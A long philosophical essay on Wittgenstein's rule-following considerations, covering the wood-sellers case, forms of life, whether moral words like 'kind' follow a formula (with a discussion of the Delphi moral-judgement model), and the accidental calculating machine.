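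Miller (2019), in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity*, rejects Ginsborg's solution. He thinks that she has no adequate answer to the objection that dispositions are finite, and that she is wrong to deny that understanding a word guides a person in using it. In her 2011 article, she had already assumed that one can answer the first objection, just as one can say that salt is disposed to dissolve even though it won't dissolve in saturated water. On the second, she thought one could explain how meaning bears on correct use without supposing that it instructs the speaker. Miller also sees no reason to prefer her view to those of McDowell and Barry Stroud, who don't try to explain meaning in other terms. Her best answer is that McDowell's description fits a person who already understands "+2" better than a child who is learning it.

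Miller's remaining objection is that Ginsborg's view threatens to collapse into one of the two views it was meant to avoid, and her reply to Haddock makes this threat easier to see. Dogs also stop what they are doing when they hear a sharp tone of voice. If the child's first grasp of "no" is only a response of this kind, it is a disposition, and Ginsborg has added nothing to the dispositional view. If the child also understands that she *should* stop, the tone of voice may explain how the teacher gets this across, but not how the child is able to understand it. Ginsborg accepts that her account leaves this unexplained. She calls it only partly reductive, because it relies on one attitude that she doesn't try to explain in simpler terms, that of taking one's own response to be appropriate.

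## The wood-sellers: whether other people could go on differently

The pupil who writes 1004 is alone among people who write 1002. In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, compiled from his manuscripts after his death, Wittgenstein imagines a whole people who seem to go wrong but agree with one another.

Wittgenstein first imagines people who stack logs, measure the length, breadth and height of the stack, multiply the three numbers and ask for that many pence. They don't know why they do it this way. Others might sell wood by weight, set the price by the age and strength of the woodcutter, or simply give the wood away. These practices are easy to understand, but in §149 he imagines people who pile timber in heaps of arbitrary, varying height and charge by the area of ground each heap covers. They even justify this by saying, "Of course, if you buy more timber, you must pay more."

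### One stack at three prices

A stack of wood 2 metres long, 1 metre wide and 2 metres high covers 2 square metres of ground, so at 10 coins per square metre it costs 20 coins. If the seller's son lifts off the top half and lays it alongside, the same wood covers 4 square metres and costs 40 coins. Spreading it out further would raise the price again.

| Height of stack | Ground covered | Volume | Their price | Price at 5 coins per cubic metre |
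|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2 m² | 4 m³ | 20 | 20 |
| 1 m | 4 m² | 4 m³ | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 m | 8 m² | 4 m³ | 80 | 20 |

So far these people calculate as everyone else does. They multiply 4 by 10 and get 40. Carpet dealers also charge by area, and perhaps the wood-sellers' grandparents stacked everything to the same height, so that measuring the ground was a quick way to measure the wood.

The first difficulty is what the wood-sellers mean by "more". Wittgenstein considers taking a heap that they call small and laying the logs around until it becomes a "big" one, which might convince them. If it did, David Cerbone says in an essay on the case in Crary and Read's *The New Wittgenstein* (2000), they had made a mistake, like children whom an adult corrects. The psychologist Jean Piaget found that real children make a similar mistake. At about five, they often say that a row of counters has more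 in it after someone spreads the counters out.

But perhaps the wood-sellers answer, "Yes, now it's a lot of wood and costs more." Wittgenstein says this would be the end of the matter. We should presumably say that they don't mean what we mean by "a lot of wood" and have a different system of payment. Cerbone retells the story with an unfamiliar word to show how much the familiar one leads us to assume. The sellers call a heap "plonk wood" when it covers more ground, and they call the same logs "now plonk wood" after someone spreads them out. No visitor would assume that "plonk" meant "more". If they also said "plonk silver" for a larger number of coins, the word might mean "more valuable". They might prize spread-out wood for its looks or because of a belief about spirits, in which case they would not be wrong about how much wood there is.

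A visitor could test this by buying the tall stack for 20 coins, spreading it out and selling it back for 40. The sellers pile it up again and she buys it for 20. If she started with 20 coins, she has 220 after ten rounds, without supplying any new wood. The sellers may notice and fix a standard height, which would suggest that they had cared about the quantity of wood all along. Or they may admire her for turning a little wood into a lot, as people admire a baker who turns flour into bread.

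In the second case, she should talk to a builder. A roof needs the same number of logs however they were stacked in the yard. If the builder has another word for the amount of wood a roof needs, these people have our notion of quantity but don't use it in selling. But suppose he has no such word, expects the spread-out stack to cover two roofs, runs out halfway through, and doesn't think this needs explaining. The visitor would then no longer know what he had expected. So the wood-sellers may be mistaken, mean something else, or be unintelligible, depending on facts about their lives that Wittgenstein leaves out.

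### A decision at every step

Many philosophers have held that arithmetic is true by convention. Schroeder (2017) describes a simple version, in which one can prove that 7 + 5 = 12 by replacing signs with their definitions. On this view, people choose the definitions but not what follows from them. The pupil in §185 is a problem for this view because he and his teacher disagree about what follows. According to Schroeder, some critics conclude that only an implausibly radical conventionalism is consistent with Wittgenstein's remarks on rules.

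In *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Mathematics* (1959), the English philosopher Michael Dummett attributed this radical view to Wittgenstein himself and called it "full-blooded". On this view, a statement is necessary because people have decided to treat that particular statement as beyond challenge. No earlier convention forces the decision on them, so they are free again at the next step. Dummett had some support in §186 of the *Investigations*, where Wittgenstein writes that it would almost be more correct to say that every stage needs a new decision than that it needs an intuition. On Dummett's reading, the wood-sellers would have decided differently about what to count as more wood, and neither they nor we would have overlooked anything.

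Dummett did not accept the view he found in Wittgenstein. He imagined someone who can count but has never learned to add. This person counts five boys and seven girls, and then counts thirteen children. We say that he must have miscounted. If "7 + 5 = 12" merely recorded our decision to say this, his counting might have been wrong only because of that decision. But Dummett thought that the person must have done something, such as counting a child twice, that he would himself have called a mistake if he had noticed it. Dummett also complained that Wittgenstein's examples of people who calculate differently were thin and unconvincing.

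Dummett's reading also fits badly with §219, where Wittgenstein says that he does not choose when he follows a rule. Still, *Wittgenstein on Logical Necessity*, an essay that compares this reading with a rival one, credits Dummett with noticing that decisions have some role. One plausible role is in extending a practice. People who had only ever counted down to 1 had to decide whether to go on to 0 and −1, but nobody has to make such a decision about what comes after 1000.

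### An alternative that fades when examined

The rival reading comes from the American philosopher Barry Stroud, who answered Dummett in *Wittgenstein and Logical Necessity* (1965). Riegelnik's *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers* explains that Stroud used the case to avoid both conventionalism and the Platonism of the German logician Gottlob Frege. Frege had said that beings whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours would show "a hitherto unknown kind of madness". Shortly after introducing the wood-sellers, Wittgenstein remarks that Frege never said what this madness would really be like.

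Stroud tried to find out by asking what else the wood-sellers would have to believe. On their view, a plank on its narrow edge should become more wood when someone turns it onto its broad face. A man could pick up as much wood as he could lift, drop it, and find that he had been carrying more than he could lift. A house might contain less wood than another house half its size built to the same plan. Stroud also asked whether these people think they shrink when they stand on one leg. One can invent an answer to each question, but the answer changes what they mean by weighing, lifting or building, and raises further questions. He concluded that the case had seemed easy to understand only because we had heard so little about it.

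This gave him a reply to Dummett. It is a contingent fact that people count and infer as they do, but it doesn't follow that they chose this way from a list of options, or that anyone can describe another way in full. We can understand that there might have been alternatives without knowing what it would be like to live by one.

Cerbone goes further and says that Frege's beings are not a possibility at all. He uses Quine's argument about translation to support this. Suppose an anthropologist reports that some people accept sentences of the form "q ka bu q", which his dictionary translates as "q and not q". This is overwhelming evidence that the dictionary is wrong. So nobody could discover a people who thought illogically, because the evidence that they did would always be better evidence of a bad translation. Cerbone concludes that there is no other way of thinking for us to be shut out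 from.

He seems right about "q and not q". But charging for wood by the ground it covers doesn't contradict anything, and he found a sensible translation of "plonk". The wood-sellers are at most strange, and Hacker denies that Wittgenstein thought we couldn't understand strange concepts. Some philosophers have doubted that anyone could measure with elastic rulers. Hacker replies that people do something similar whenever they price goods in foreign currencies, whose exchange rates rise and fall. He also cites a remark in which Wittgenstein says that other concepts will seem natural if we imagine certain general facts of nature to be different.

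This is easy to do for the wood-sellers. Suppose that in their climate any log that rests on another log rots within the hour. Only the bottom layer of a heap is then fit to use, so it makes sense to charge by the ground covered, and someone who spreads out a fresh stack in time saves more wood for the buyer. This supports Hacker, since the practice is now fully intelligible. It also fits Stroud's argument, because these people no longer disagree with us about quantity. They count usable logs, as anyone else in their forest would.

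### The explorer and the lion

The explorer of §206 could begin to interpret a strange language because she shared a good deal of behaviour with its speakers. In §207 Wittgenstein describes people with whom shared behaviour isn't enough. They go about ordinary human activities and seem to talk as they do so. Their actions look reasonable, but she can't learn their language because she finds no regular connection between their sounds and what they do. The sounds still have some function, since if someone gags one of these people, the others fall into confusion, as builders would if their foreman lost his voice. Wittgenstein says there isn't enough regularity for us to call these sounds a language.

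The wood-sellers raise nearly the opposite difficulty. They apply "a lot of wood" so regularly that a visitor could learn to use the phrase within an hour, but she might still have no idea why anyone would want to use it.

In the text that earlier editions printed as Part II, Wittgenstein writes, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Just before this, he says that one human being can be a complete enigma to another, as a traveller learns in a country with entirely strange traditions, even if she has mastered its language. So knowing what the words mean may not be enough for understanding the people who say them. This is a weaker claim than that every form of life is closed to outsiders, which some readers have taken the lion remark to mean and which Hacker lists among the misunderstandings of the phrase "form of life". A zookeeper can already tell when a lion is hungry or about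 to spring. If the lion began to speak, she would probably understand its use of "meat" much better than its use of "sorry".

Wittgenstein says of the people in the strange country that we cannot find our feet with them. In *The Availability of Wittgenstein's Later Philosophy* (1962), the American philosopher Stanley Cavell notes that the German idiom literally means that we cannot find ourselves in them. He adds that we, who can speak for one another, find that we cannot speak for *them*. On Cavell's view, someone who says "we call this more wood" speaks for other people without consulting them, and they may refuse to go along. The wood-sellers would be refusing if they answered "Yes, now it's a lot". If no demonstration changed their minds, she would have learned that her "we" does not include them.

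In *The Claim of Reason* (1979), Cavell accepts that convention goes very deep in human life, but he doesn't mean that people decided on it. The conventions that concern him express needs of conduct and feeling that all human beings share, rather than differences between peoples, so people could not abolish them by legislation. This separates him from Dummett and explains why the wood-sellers are so disturbing on his reading, since they look human but seem to lack something he took all humans to have.

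### Whether truth is relative to "us"

If people might have gone on differently, arithmetic may seem true only *for us*. The English philosopher Bernard Williams examined this worry in *Wittgenstein and Idealism*, a lecture from the early 1970s. One of the arguments he discusses goes roughly like this when applied to a sum:

1. The sentence "7 + 5 = 12" has the meaning that we give it.
2. We could not give it that meaning unless people agreed in how they count.
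3. So unless people agreed in how they count, the sentence would not have that meaning.
4. If it had no meaning, it would not be true.
5. So unless people agreed in how they count, "7 + 5 = 12" would not be true.

The third step requires that the sentence would have had no meaning at all, so assume that nobody would have used it for anything else. The conclusion is about the sentence "7 + 5 = 12", and it doesn't imply that seven and five made twelve only after people had learned to count. If nobody had ever counted, those marks would have had no meaning, so they would have been neither true nor false. But seven pebbles and five more on an empty beach would still have been twelve pebbles by the arithmetic that people have now, which is the arithmetic anyone uses in describing that beach.

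Soon after discussing the wood-sellers, Wittgenstein says that logic comes before any correspondence between words and reality, just as establishing a method of measurement comes before the correctness of a statement of length. Measuring in metres is a contingent practice, since people could have done without it, but that alone does not make its results contingent. Once people have adopted the metre, they do not also decide whether the stack is two metres high.

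Bernard Williams had a deeper worry, which this reply doesn't remove. In his early work Wittgenstein wrote that the limits of my language mean the limits of my world. Williams thought that in the later work "we" had taken the place of "I". Nobody can compare the outlook of this "we" with others from a neutral position, as they might compare one tribe with another, because any comparison, including the one with the wood-sellers, uses our words and reflects our interests. So everything anyone can say about the world expresses human concerns that have no further explanation, which Williams considered a kind of idealism.

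The American philosopher Jonathan Lear took up this "we" in *The Disappearing "We"* (1984). The supposed relativity can be expressed as "We are so minded that 7 + 5 = 12", which seems to leave room for people who are minded differently and get another answer. But every attempt to describe such people breaks down, much as the description of the wood-sellers did when Stroud tried to fill in the rest of their lives. If there is no other way of being minded to contrast with ours, "We are so minded that" adds nothing to "7 + 5 = 12", and the "we" disappears.

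Lear's point is effective against the relativist, who needs two parties with rival answers to the same question. The wood-sellers are answering a different question if "plonk" means "covering more ground", and they are wrong if it means "more wood". But the point also creates a problem, because if nobody can make sense of being otherwise minded, it is hard to say what is contingent about the way we are. Perhaps it is only that people could stop going on as they do. An epidemic that damaged memory could end arithmetic within a generation without putting another arithmetic in its place.

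Wittgenstein also does not treat a tribe's agreement as making its beliefs true. Meredith Williams, in *The Human Form of Life*, cites a passage of *On Certainty* about people who believe that human beings sometimes get to the moon. Wittgenstein says that they are wrong however sure they are, and that our system of knowledge is evidently the richer one. The passage shows that he allowed for mistakes that a whole people shares. The first moon landing came about two decades after he wrote it, so the passage is also a useful warning against assuming that the mistaken people are always the other tribe.

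### One human form of life or many

How far the wood-sellers are from us depends partly on what counts as the same form of life. Hacker argues that forms of life are cultural and that human beings have many. In the *Brown Book*, Wittgenstein equates imagining a language with imagining a culture. Hacker notes that some societies were satisfied with "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, many", and that people who knew only the natural numbers didn't find it natural to count down past zero. He thinks the Elizabethans surely did not share our form of life, although they spoke English. But he says we can't answer whether all English-speaking peoples share one form of life apart from a particular context.

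In *This New Yet Unapproachable America* (1989), Cavell distinguishes two ways forms of life can differ. Horizontal differences are between one human arrangement and another, such as barter and credit. Vertical differences are between human and animal ways of living, such as eating with a fork and pawing or pecking at food. He thought readers who attend only to the horizontal differences make Wittgenstein sound too much like a conventionalist.

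According to Meredith Williams, Anna Boncompagni's *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life* (2022) describes three disputes among readers, over whether a form of life is natural or cultural, whether there is one or many, and whether it is something for anthropologists to describe or a condition for anything to have meaning at all. Boncompagni thinks Wittgenstein wasn't interested in saying what a form of life is, and used the phrase to direct attention to the activities that surround a piece of language. Williams objects that the phrase can't direct anyone's attention to other ways of living unless it means something. She answers "both" to the first two questions. She thinks there is one human form of life, because language shapes every part of it, bodily skills included, and that within it people lead many different cultural lives.

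These answers have different consequences for who can share in agreement about a rule. If there is a single form of life and it rests on human biology, any child can grow into any human practice, but a creature with another kind of body might never fully belong, however well its answers matched. If forms of life are cultures, even a neighbour has to be trained in a practice before she can belong to it, and calling a form of life a culture leaves open which creatures can respond to that training.

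Suppose a couple from our society adopt a wood-seller's baby. If the wood-sellers differ from us only in culture, she will say at ten that spreading out a stack doesn't change the amount of wood, and she can learn her birth parents' prices later, as travellers learn a foreign currency. Children from societies with few number words do learn ordinary arithmetic at school, which suggests that Hacker's examples are cultural differences of this kind. But if she has had the same lessons as her classmates and still sees more wood whenever someone spreads out a stack, she has the same difficulty as the pupil at 1000, and her upbringing has not removed it.

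## The word "kind": applying moral terms without a formula

A teacher explaining "+2" can write down a formula, though her pupil may still misapply it. Parents teaching a child the word "kind" have no formula to give. They tell her that it was kind to share the biscuit and unkind to laugh at the boy who fell over, and a few years later she uses the word for acts that look nothing like these examples.

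### Four kind acts

A woman whose cancer has spread asks her doctor how long she has. He sits down, tells her it is probably months, and stays while she takes this in. His next patient has the same illness, but says he doesn't want to hear any figures before his daughter's wedding on Saturday. The doctor talks to him about pain relief and leaves the figures until Monday.

A man asks his sister for £500. He gambles, so she refuses, but she brings him a week's shopping and sits with him while he rings a helpline. That evening her neighbour asks for £500 because his van has broken down and he will lose his job without it. She agrees before he finishes explaining.

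Most English speakers would quickly call all four acts kind, but they would find it much harder to give a definition that covers all four. If kindness is sparing people's feelings, the doctor was not kind to the first patient, who cried. If it is giving people what they ask for, the sister was not kind to her brother. "Doing what is good for someone" fits all four acts, but it also fits a bad-tempered dentist who fills a tooth. Adding "out of concern for them" excludes the dentist but still includes an aunt who reads her niece's diary because she worries about her. The concern may well have to be respectful too, but anyone who can't tell whether the aunt was kind will probably have just as much trouble telling whether she was respectful. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, also uses kindness as his example, and he remarks in a note that any universal formula will contain words that give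 rise to hard cases of their own.

McDowell adds that sparing one person's feelings is sometimes wrong because another person has a right that matters more. If the £500 was her flatmate's rent, the sister should not have lent it, however upset the neighbour would have been. McDowell assumes that a genuine virtue produces only right conduct, so a person with the virtue of kindness must also be able to tell when fairness comes first. He concludes that nobody fully possesses one virtue without possessing them all. Many speakers would disagree and call such a loan kind but wrong, and the definitions above don't settle whether it was kind either.

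### What Cavell thinks the word rests on

Cavell describes this way of extending words in "The Availability of Wittgenstein's Later Philosophy", in a passage quoted in full in Donatelli's *Wittgenstein and Forms of Life* (2023). We learn words in certain contexts, Cavell writes, and others then expect us to project them into further contexts. Nothing ensures that we will do so, or that we will all make the same projections. He rejects philosophers' hope that a grasp of universals (general properties, such as kindness itself) or of books of rules would ensure it.

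According to Cavell, people mostly make the same projections because they share "routes of interest and feeling". They also share senses of humour and of significance, and a sense of what is outrageous, what is similar to what else, and what counts as a rebuke or as forgiveness. He calls all this "the whirl of organism Wittgenstein calls 'forms of life'", and says that human speech and community rest on nothing more, but nothing less, than this.

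The four cases draw on much of this list, though it looks haphazard. Someone who could not tell a firm answer from a rebuff would think the sister was cruel. Someone to whom weddings meant nothing might take the doctor's silence for cowardice. A joke from the doctor may be kind to one patient and unbearable for the other, and he needs a sense of humour to know which.

Cavell calls this vision terrifying. When the sister calls her refusal kind, she speaks for other people, just as the wood-sellers' visitor does in saying what "we" call more wood. But her brother's wife may not agree with her.

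### McDowell's comparison with "add 2"

McDowell quotes the same passage and describes the terror as a kind of vertigo at the thought that only shared forms of life keep our use of words consistent. He thinks this vertigo drives people to a prejudice about reason, namely that anyone who applies a word consistently must be following a principle that someone could in theory state.

This creates a dilemma in hard cases. Suppose the wife says that refusing the loan was unkind. The sister argues with her, runs out of arguments, and says, "You simply aren't seeing it." If the prejudice is correct, either the sister is relying on a formula that she can't yet put into words, and could prove her point if she stated it, or there is nothing for the wife to see, and the sister is only deciding what to call her own behaviour.

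McDowell replies that a formula would not provide the security people want from it. When someone follows the formula "Add 2", we are rightly confident that she will write 1002 after 1000, although what she has written so far would also fit a mental mechanism that produces 1004 next. Our confidence therefore gains nothing from picturing her understanding as a mechanism that produces the right numbers, as we are inclined to do. We are also confident that she won't feel, as she writes 1002, that habit has taken over from reason and that she is no longer going on in the same way, and the supposed mechanism doesn't add to this confidence either. So even arithmetic depends on a shared sense of what is similar to what, and if writing 1002 is still more than a mere decision, this dependence doesn't make applying "kind" a mere decision.

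The same reasoning applies to learning. It seems remarkable that a child can apply a word to new cases after so few examples. The prejudice makes it more remarkable, because she would have to guess a formula that no adult can state. McDowell says instead that, given a common human nature and shared forms of life, such teaching can alter and enrich a learner's sensitivity to similarities. He calls this a remarkable fact himself, and it is hardly an explanation, but it doesn't require the child to guess a formula.

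McDowell acknowledges in another note that the comparison with "+2" has a limit. He says there are no hard cases in mathematics, whereas disputes about a word like "kind" show that people share the "whirl of organism" only in part. When the girl in the valley got 609, her neighbours could add the column her way and compare the two workings. The sister can describe her brother's history, recall what happened to the last loan, or wait to see whether he thanks her, though he might be grateful in a year for something that was unkind when she did it. McDowell counts such attempts at persuasion as appeals to reason, although they don't compel agreement as a proof does. So the comparison supports the claim that "kind" can be a genuine concept without a formula, but it doesn't show that every dispute about kindness has an answer. McDowell doesn't claim that there is always one right answer about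 what to do.

### The outsider who tries to predict

In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), McDowell turned these ideas against non-cognitivists, who hold that moral judgements express attitudes rather than beliefs about how things are. *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg 2007) reconstructs his argument. Some non-cognitivists divide the meaning of a word like "kind" into a neutral description of certain behaviour and an attitude of approval towards it. McDowell replies that if this were always possible, an outsider could learn the description alone and use it to predict which new acts a community would call kind, without sharing its admiration for them or even trying to understand it. He doubts that she always could, because kind acts may have nothing in common that she could recognise without understanding the concern behind people's use of the word. Philosophers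 call such a concept shapeless.

McNaughton and Rawling's example of tin openers, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, makes the idea less mysterious. Every tin opener is a physical object, but physics gives no reason to group a spike on a handle with an electric gadget. Yet someone who knows about tins can sort a drawer of tin openers in seconds.

The English philosopher Richard Hare, one of McDowell's targets, replied using the word "kind". He imagined being a hard-bitten man who recognises the qualities that people call kind but does not esteem them. Hare thought that such a man, on meeting someone with slightly different qualities, could easily predict that people who esteem the old ones would esteem these too and use the same word. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes that "kind" has a purely descriptive sense, which is what the outsider was meant to test. The hard-bitten man also makes his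 prediction by working out what other people are likely to esteem. He understands their concern without sharing it, and McDowell allowed that someone like this might succeed. Similarly, a person who hates tinned food can sort tin openers if she knows what they are for.

Blomberg takes a more damaging objection from Gerald Lang, who uses the remarks on rules against McDowell. McDowell assumes that the outsider could predict how people will use a word if it picked out a natural class of things. But the outsider might go wrong even with "+2", as the pupil in §185 did, so her failure with "kind" doesn't show anything special about moral words. Lang seems to be right. The remarks on rules can answer the charge that "kind" needs a formula to be a real concept, but any evidence that the concept is shapeless has to come from particular cases, such as the patients and the loans.

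### Reacting without perceiving

Blackburn, who replied to McDowell in *Reply: Rule-Following and Moral Realism* (1981), can accept that the outsider fails. People may share a tendency to warm to certain acts, and this tendency may be so complex that nobody can say what triggers it, so an outsider who lacked it could not follow their use of "kind". But the natural features of the acts and people's natural reactions to them would be enough to explain why everyone else agrees, without supposing that anyone *perceives* kindness. Similarly, nobody can state what all funny things have in common, and an outsider without our sense of humour could not predict when an audience will laugh. Yet few people conclude that the audience is detecting a feature of the world that the outsider cannot see.

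*Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency* (2005) explains the disagreement between Blackburn and McDowell in terms of inputs and outputs. Inputs, such as beliefs and perceptions, represent how things are, while outputs, such as desires, represent how someone would like them to be. Blackburn classes moral judgements as outputs, of a sort he calls stable concerns, while McDowell classes them as both inputs and outputs.

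McDowell argues for this with the example of a person who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. Her concern for her friends and her knowledge that this friend needs comforting explain what she did, but not why the friend's trouble was the fact that stood out for her. McDowell says that in a virtuous person, such a fact silences the attractions of the party rather than outweighing them, so she no longer sees them as a reason to go. To understand why she sees the situation this way, we need her whole conception of how to live, and nobody can say what that is apart from the way she sees particular situations. So we cannot divide her view of the situation into a neutral perception and a separate desire.

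This argument works well against the theory that "kind" means a description plus approval. But McDowell also mentions a subtler opponent, who gives up that division and says only that such ways of seeing depend on human emotions, and so are not judgements about an independent reality. In 1979 he said that he could not deal with this opponent properly and that he suspected the view comes from "a philistine scientism". Blackburn's position is close to this one, so the 1979 argument does little to refute it.

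People's corrections of their own moral judgments don't settle the dispute between McDowell and Blackburn. Suppose the sister realises months later that she refused the loan partly to get back at her brother over an old quarrel, and decides that she wasn't kind after all. She has discovered something, but it is a fact about her motives, and Blackburn can say that learning it changed her attitude to the refusal. Both accounts fit everything she says. McDowell's is closer to how people talk, since they say that they now *see* an act was unkind, while Blackburn's assumes less about what there is to see.

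### Catching a pattern

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, attack the idea of shapelessness. Their target is particularism, the view that no exceptionless principles connect descriptions of acts with moral verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests Aristotle as its forefather, because he thought that moral generalisations hold only for the most part. Jackson, Pettit and Smith give the example of someone who hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and decides that it was right. Finally she learns that many more lives were lost as a result, and returns to her first verdict. Each change of verdict follows new descriptive information.

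They argue, roughly, that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some way that one can describe without moral words. People learn a moral word from a finite number of examples, then largely agree when they apply it to new cases. If the acts to which it applies had no descriptive pattern, a learner could not infer from the examples how to apply the word to new cases, and her later agreement with other people would be luck. They conclude that there must be a pattern, perhaps one too complicated for anyone to write down, and that she must have learned it.

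Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, finds no compelling argument here for giving up shapelessness. Jackson, Pettit and Smith also point out that people constantly appeal to likenesses in moral disputes. The brother's wife can say, "You lent your neighbour the same sum on the same day," and the sister must then point to a difference that matters. *Defending "Restricted Particularism" from Jackson, Pettit & Smith* accepts that ordinary speakers are committed to the relevance of such likenesses, and tries to explain this commitment as a presupposition of moral conversation.

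The pupil in §185 suggests another reply. His examples fitted endlessly many patterns, so it is easy to say that kind acts share a pattern. The one a learner of "kind" picks up may be visible only in relation to human responses. "Acts that people with our upbringing warm to" describes such a pattern. Since human brains are part of nature, a scientist might, with enough work, specify it without moral words, but she would have to describe the brains as well as the acts. Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore have good reason to say that people use "kind" systematically, but their argument leaves open whether the system lies in the acts or in how people react to them.

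### A system that predicts verdicts

Researchers can now try this with a learner that has a great many examples and, presumably, no concern for anyone. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations, most of them from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. The resulting system, Delphi, takes a short description and returns a verdict. Added details change its verdicts much as they did in the case of the promise. Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

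Delphi's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' on 92.8 per cent of the examples held out of its training. OpenAI's GPT-3 matched them on 60.2 per cent, or 82.8 per cent when its prompt included some examples, and GPT-4 matched them on 79.5 per cent without any. (Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones.) When the researchers used only 0.1 per cent of the training examples, at most about 1,700 judgements, Delphi still reached 86.9 per cent.

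This supports Jackson, Pettit and Smith to some extent. Delphi needed only a modest number of examples to extend the crowdworkers' verdicts to new cases, so those verdicts follow a pattern that a learner can pick up from descriptions. But Delphi is not McDowell's outsider. Its underlying model had already trained on a great deal of text by writers with human concerns. The descriptions also classify what happened in human terms, such as friendship, help and deceit in "helping a friend spread fake news". To test a real outsider, someone would have to describe the four kind acts as movements and sounds. The outsider would then learn about the first patient only that a man sat down and made some noises and a woman's eyes watered. We can't tell from Delphi's score how a learner would do with such descriptions.

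The test examples also came from the same collection as the training examples. When the Allen Institute for AI put an early version of Delphi online, visitors tried stranger cases. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that this version rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, and rated it as wasteful only at $15 billion. Most people would have objected at much smaller sums, so Delphi went on from familiar sums to enormous ones differently than they would, rather like the pupil past 1000. Visitors also got it to produce racist and sexist verdicts, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the system has pervasive biases and limited cultural awareness.

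Those biases help to show that Delphi found, in the first place, a pattern in how certain people react to descriptions of acts. The training adjusted it to match the crowdworkers' verdicts, whatever led to them. One worker's mistake has little effect, because others judged similar cases differently, but if most of the workers share a prejudice, Delphi learns it too. For the same reason, a model trained on the valley's old totals would output 509, and it would get a perfect score until someone tested it against the girl's slate.

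McDowell could accept this and still say that the crowdworkers were mostly seeing moral features the acts really had, so the pattern in their reactions roughly follows a pattern in the acts. Blackburn could say that the reactions need not follow any further pattern. Both would expect a high score and expect shared prejudices to show up, so a better score would not show which of them is right.

Jiang and colleagues think some of the reactions need correcting. They base Delphi on the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for people's underlying moral views by collecting their judgements on many cases. Rawls later held that moral theory has to "work from both ends", with general principles also correcting common judgements, and the researchers recommend combining systems like Delphi with principles in this way. But people learn the words in those principles from examples too. Someone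 who applies "treat like cases alike" to the two requests for £500 still has to see whether a brother who gambles and a neighbour with a broken van are alike in the ways that matter.

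## The accidental calculating machine: whether a history of use is required

Delphi had been trained at length on human judgements before visitors asked it about Christmas presents. In Part V of *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein imagines a machine with no such history. He asks whether a calculating machine calculates, then supposes that one came into existence by accident. Someone presses its keys without meaning to, or an animal walks over them, and it gives the product of 25 and 20.

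Suppose that a storm threw the machine together in a scrapyard, and that a cat has just walked across the keys. The display shows 500, the product of 25 and 20. But nobody asked for a product, and it is doubtful that the 500 on the display is an answer at all, since a crack in dry mud might also have the shape of "500".

Wittgenstein says it is essential to mathematics that its signs are also used "in mufti", meaning in civilian clothes. For example, someone tiling a floor 25 tiles long and 20 tiles wide can multiply to find that she needs to buy 500, and if she multiplies wrongly, she will have too few or too many. He thinks this use outside mathematics gives the signs their meaning and makes the game played with them mathematics. Similarly, he says that moving chairs from one arrangement to another isn't a logical inference unless the arrangements have a role in language apart from the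 move. *Mathematics and Forms of Life* (Schroeder, 2015) summarises the general view that mathematics is embedded in a form of life and partly constitutes it.

The machine in the scrapyard has no past use, no people calculating around it, and nobody to apply its 500. To see which of these matters, suppose that a shopkeeper finds it, tries it on sums he knows, and puts it on his counter. A customer orders 25 boxes at £20 each, the display shows 500, and he charges her £500. The machine's insides and origin are the same as before. Yet it would be odd to say that the till in the next shop calculates and this one doesn't, just because a storm assembled it. (Perhaps neither does, and only the shopkeepers calculate, but then the storm still makes no difference.)

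In §200 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines two members of a tribe with no custom of playing games. They sit at a chessboard and go through the moves of a game of chess, even with all the thoughts that usually accompany them. Anyone who saw this would say that they were playing chess. Wittgenstein then imagines that they yell and stamp their feet instead, in such a way that suitable rules would translate the yells and stamps into a game of chess. He asks what right anyone would have to say that they were playing a game.

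If the accidental machine were changed in the same way, so that it whistled and flashed coloured lamps instead of showing numerals, someone could invent a code that translated its output into "25 × 20 = 500". She could just as easily invent one that translated it into "25 × 20 = 5" or a line of a hymn. The machine in the scrapyard seems to be calculating largely because its display happens to show numerals that people already use.

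### Two minutes of England

In Part VI of the *Remarks*, Wittgenstein imagines a case in which far less is missing. In the middle of a wilderness, a god creates a country that exists for only two minutes and is an exact copy of a part of England, with everything that goes on there in two minutes. Children are in school, and people are at work. One man is doing exactly what a mathematician in England does when calculating. Wittgenstein asks whether we ought to say that this two-minute man is calculating.

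He has much that the accidental machine lacked. People around him seem to be teaching multiplication and giving change. A shopkeeper may even charge somebody £500 before the two minutes are up, so calculation seems to have a little use outside mathematics. But nobody ever taught the man to multiply, although he seems to remember his lessons, and nobody will build anything with his result.

Wittgenstein doesn't answer his question directly, but asks whether we couldn't imagine a past and a continuation of these two minutes that would make us call the process something quite different. For example, the man might have spent the morning designing wallpaper with a pattern of figures, or he might be an actor rehearsing the part of a mathematician. A mathematician who dies two minutes into a sum was still calculating, because her schooling and her morning's work rule out these alternatives, but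 the copy has no schooling or earlier work that could rule them out.

Someone could reply that the copy's dispositions exclude them. If a colleague interrupted him, he would say that he was multiplying, and if he had written 510, he would cross it out on checking. This reply deserves more weight than Wittgenstein gives it in his question, since most people would feel it was unfair to the man to say that he was only making marks. However, it faces the difficulties that Kripke raised about dispositions. Nobody taught the man the word "multiplying" either, so his saying it counts as a report only if the sound already has a use among these people.

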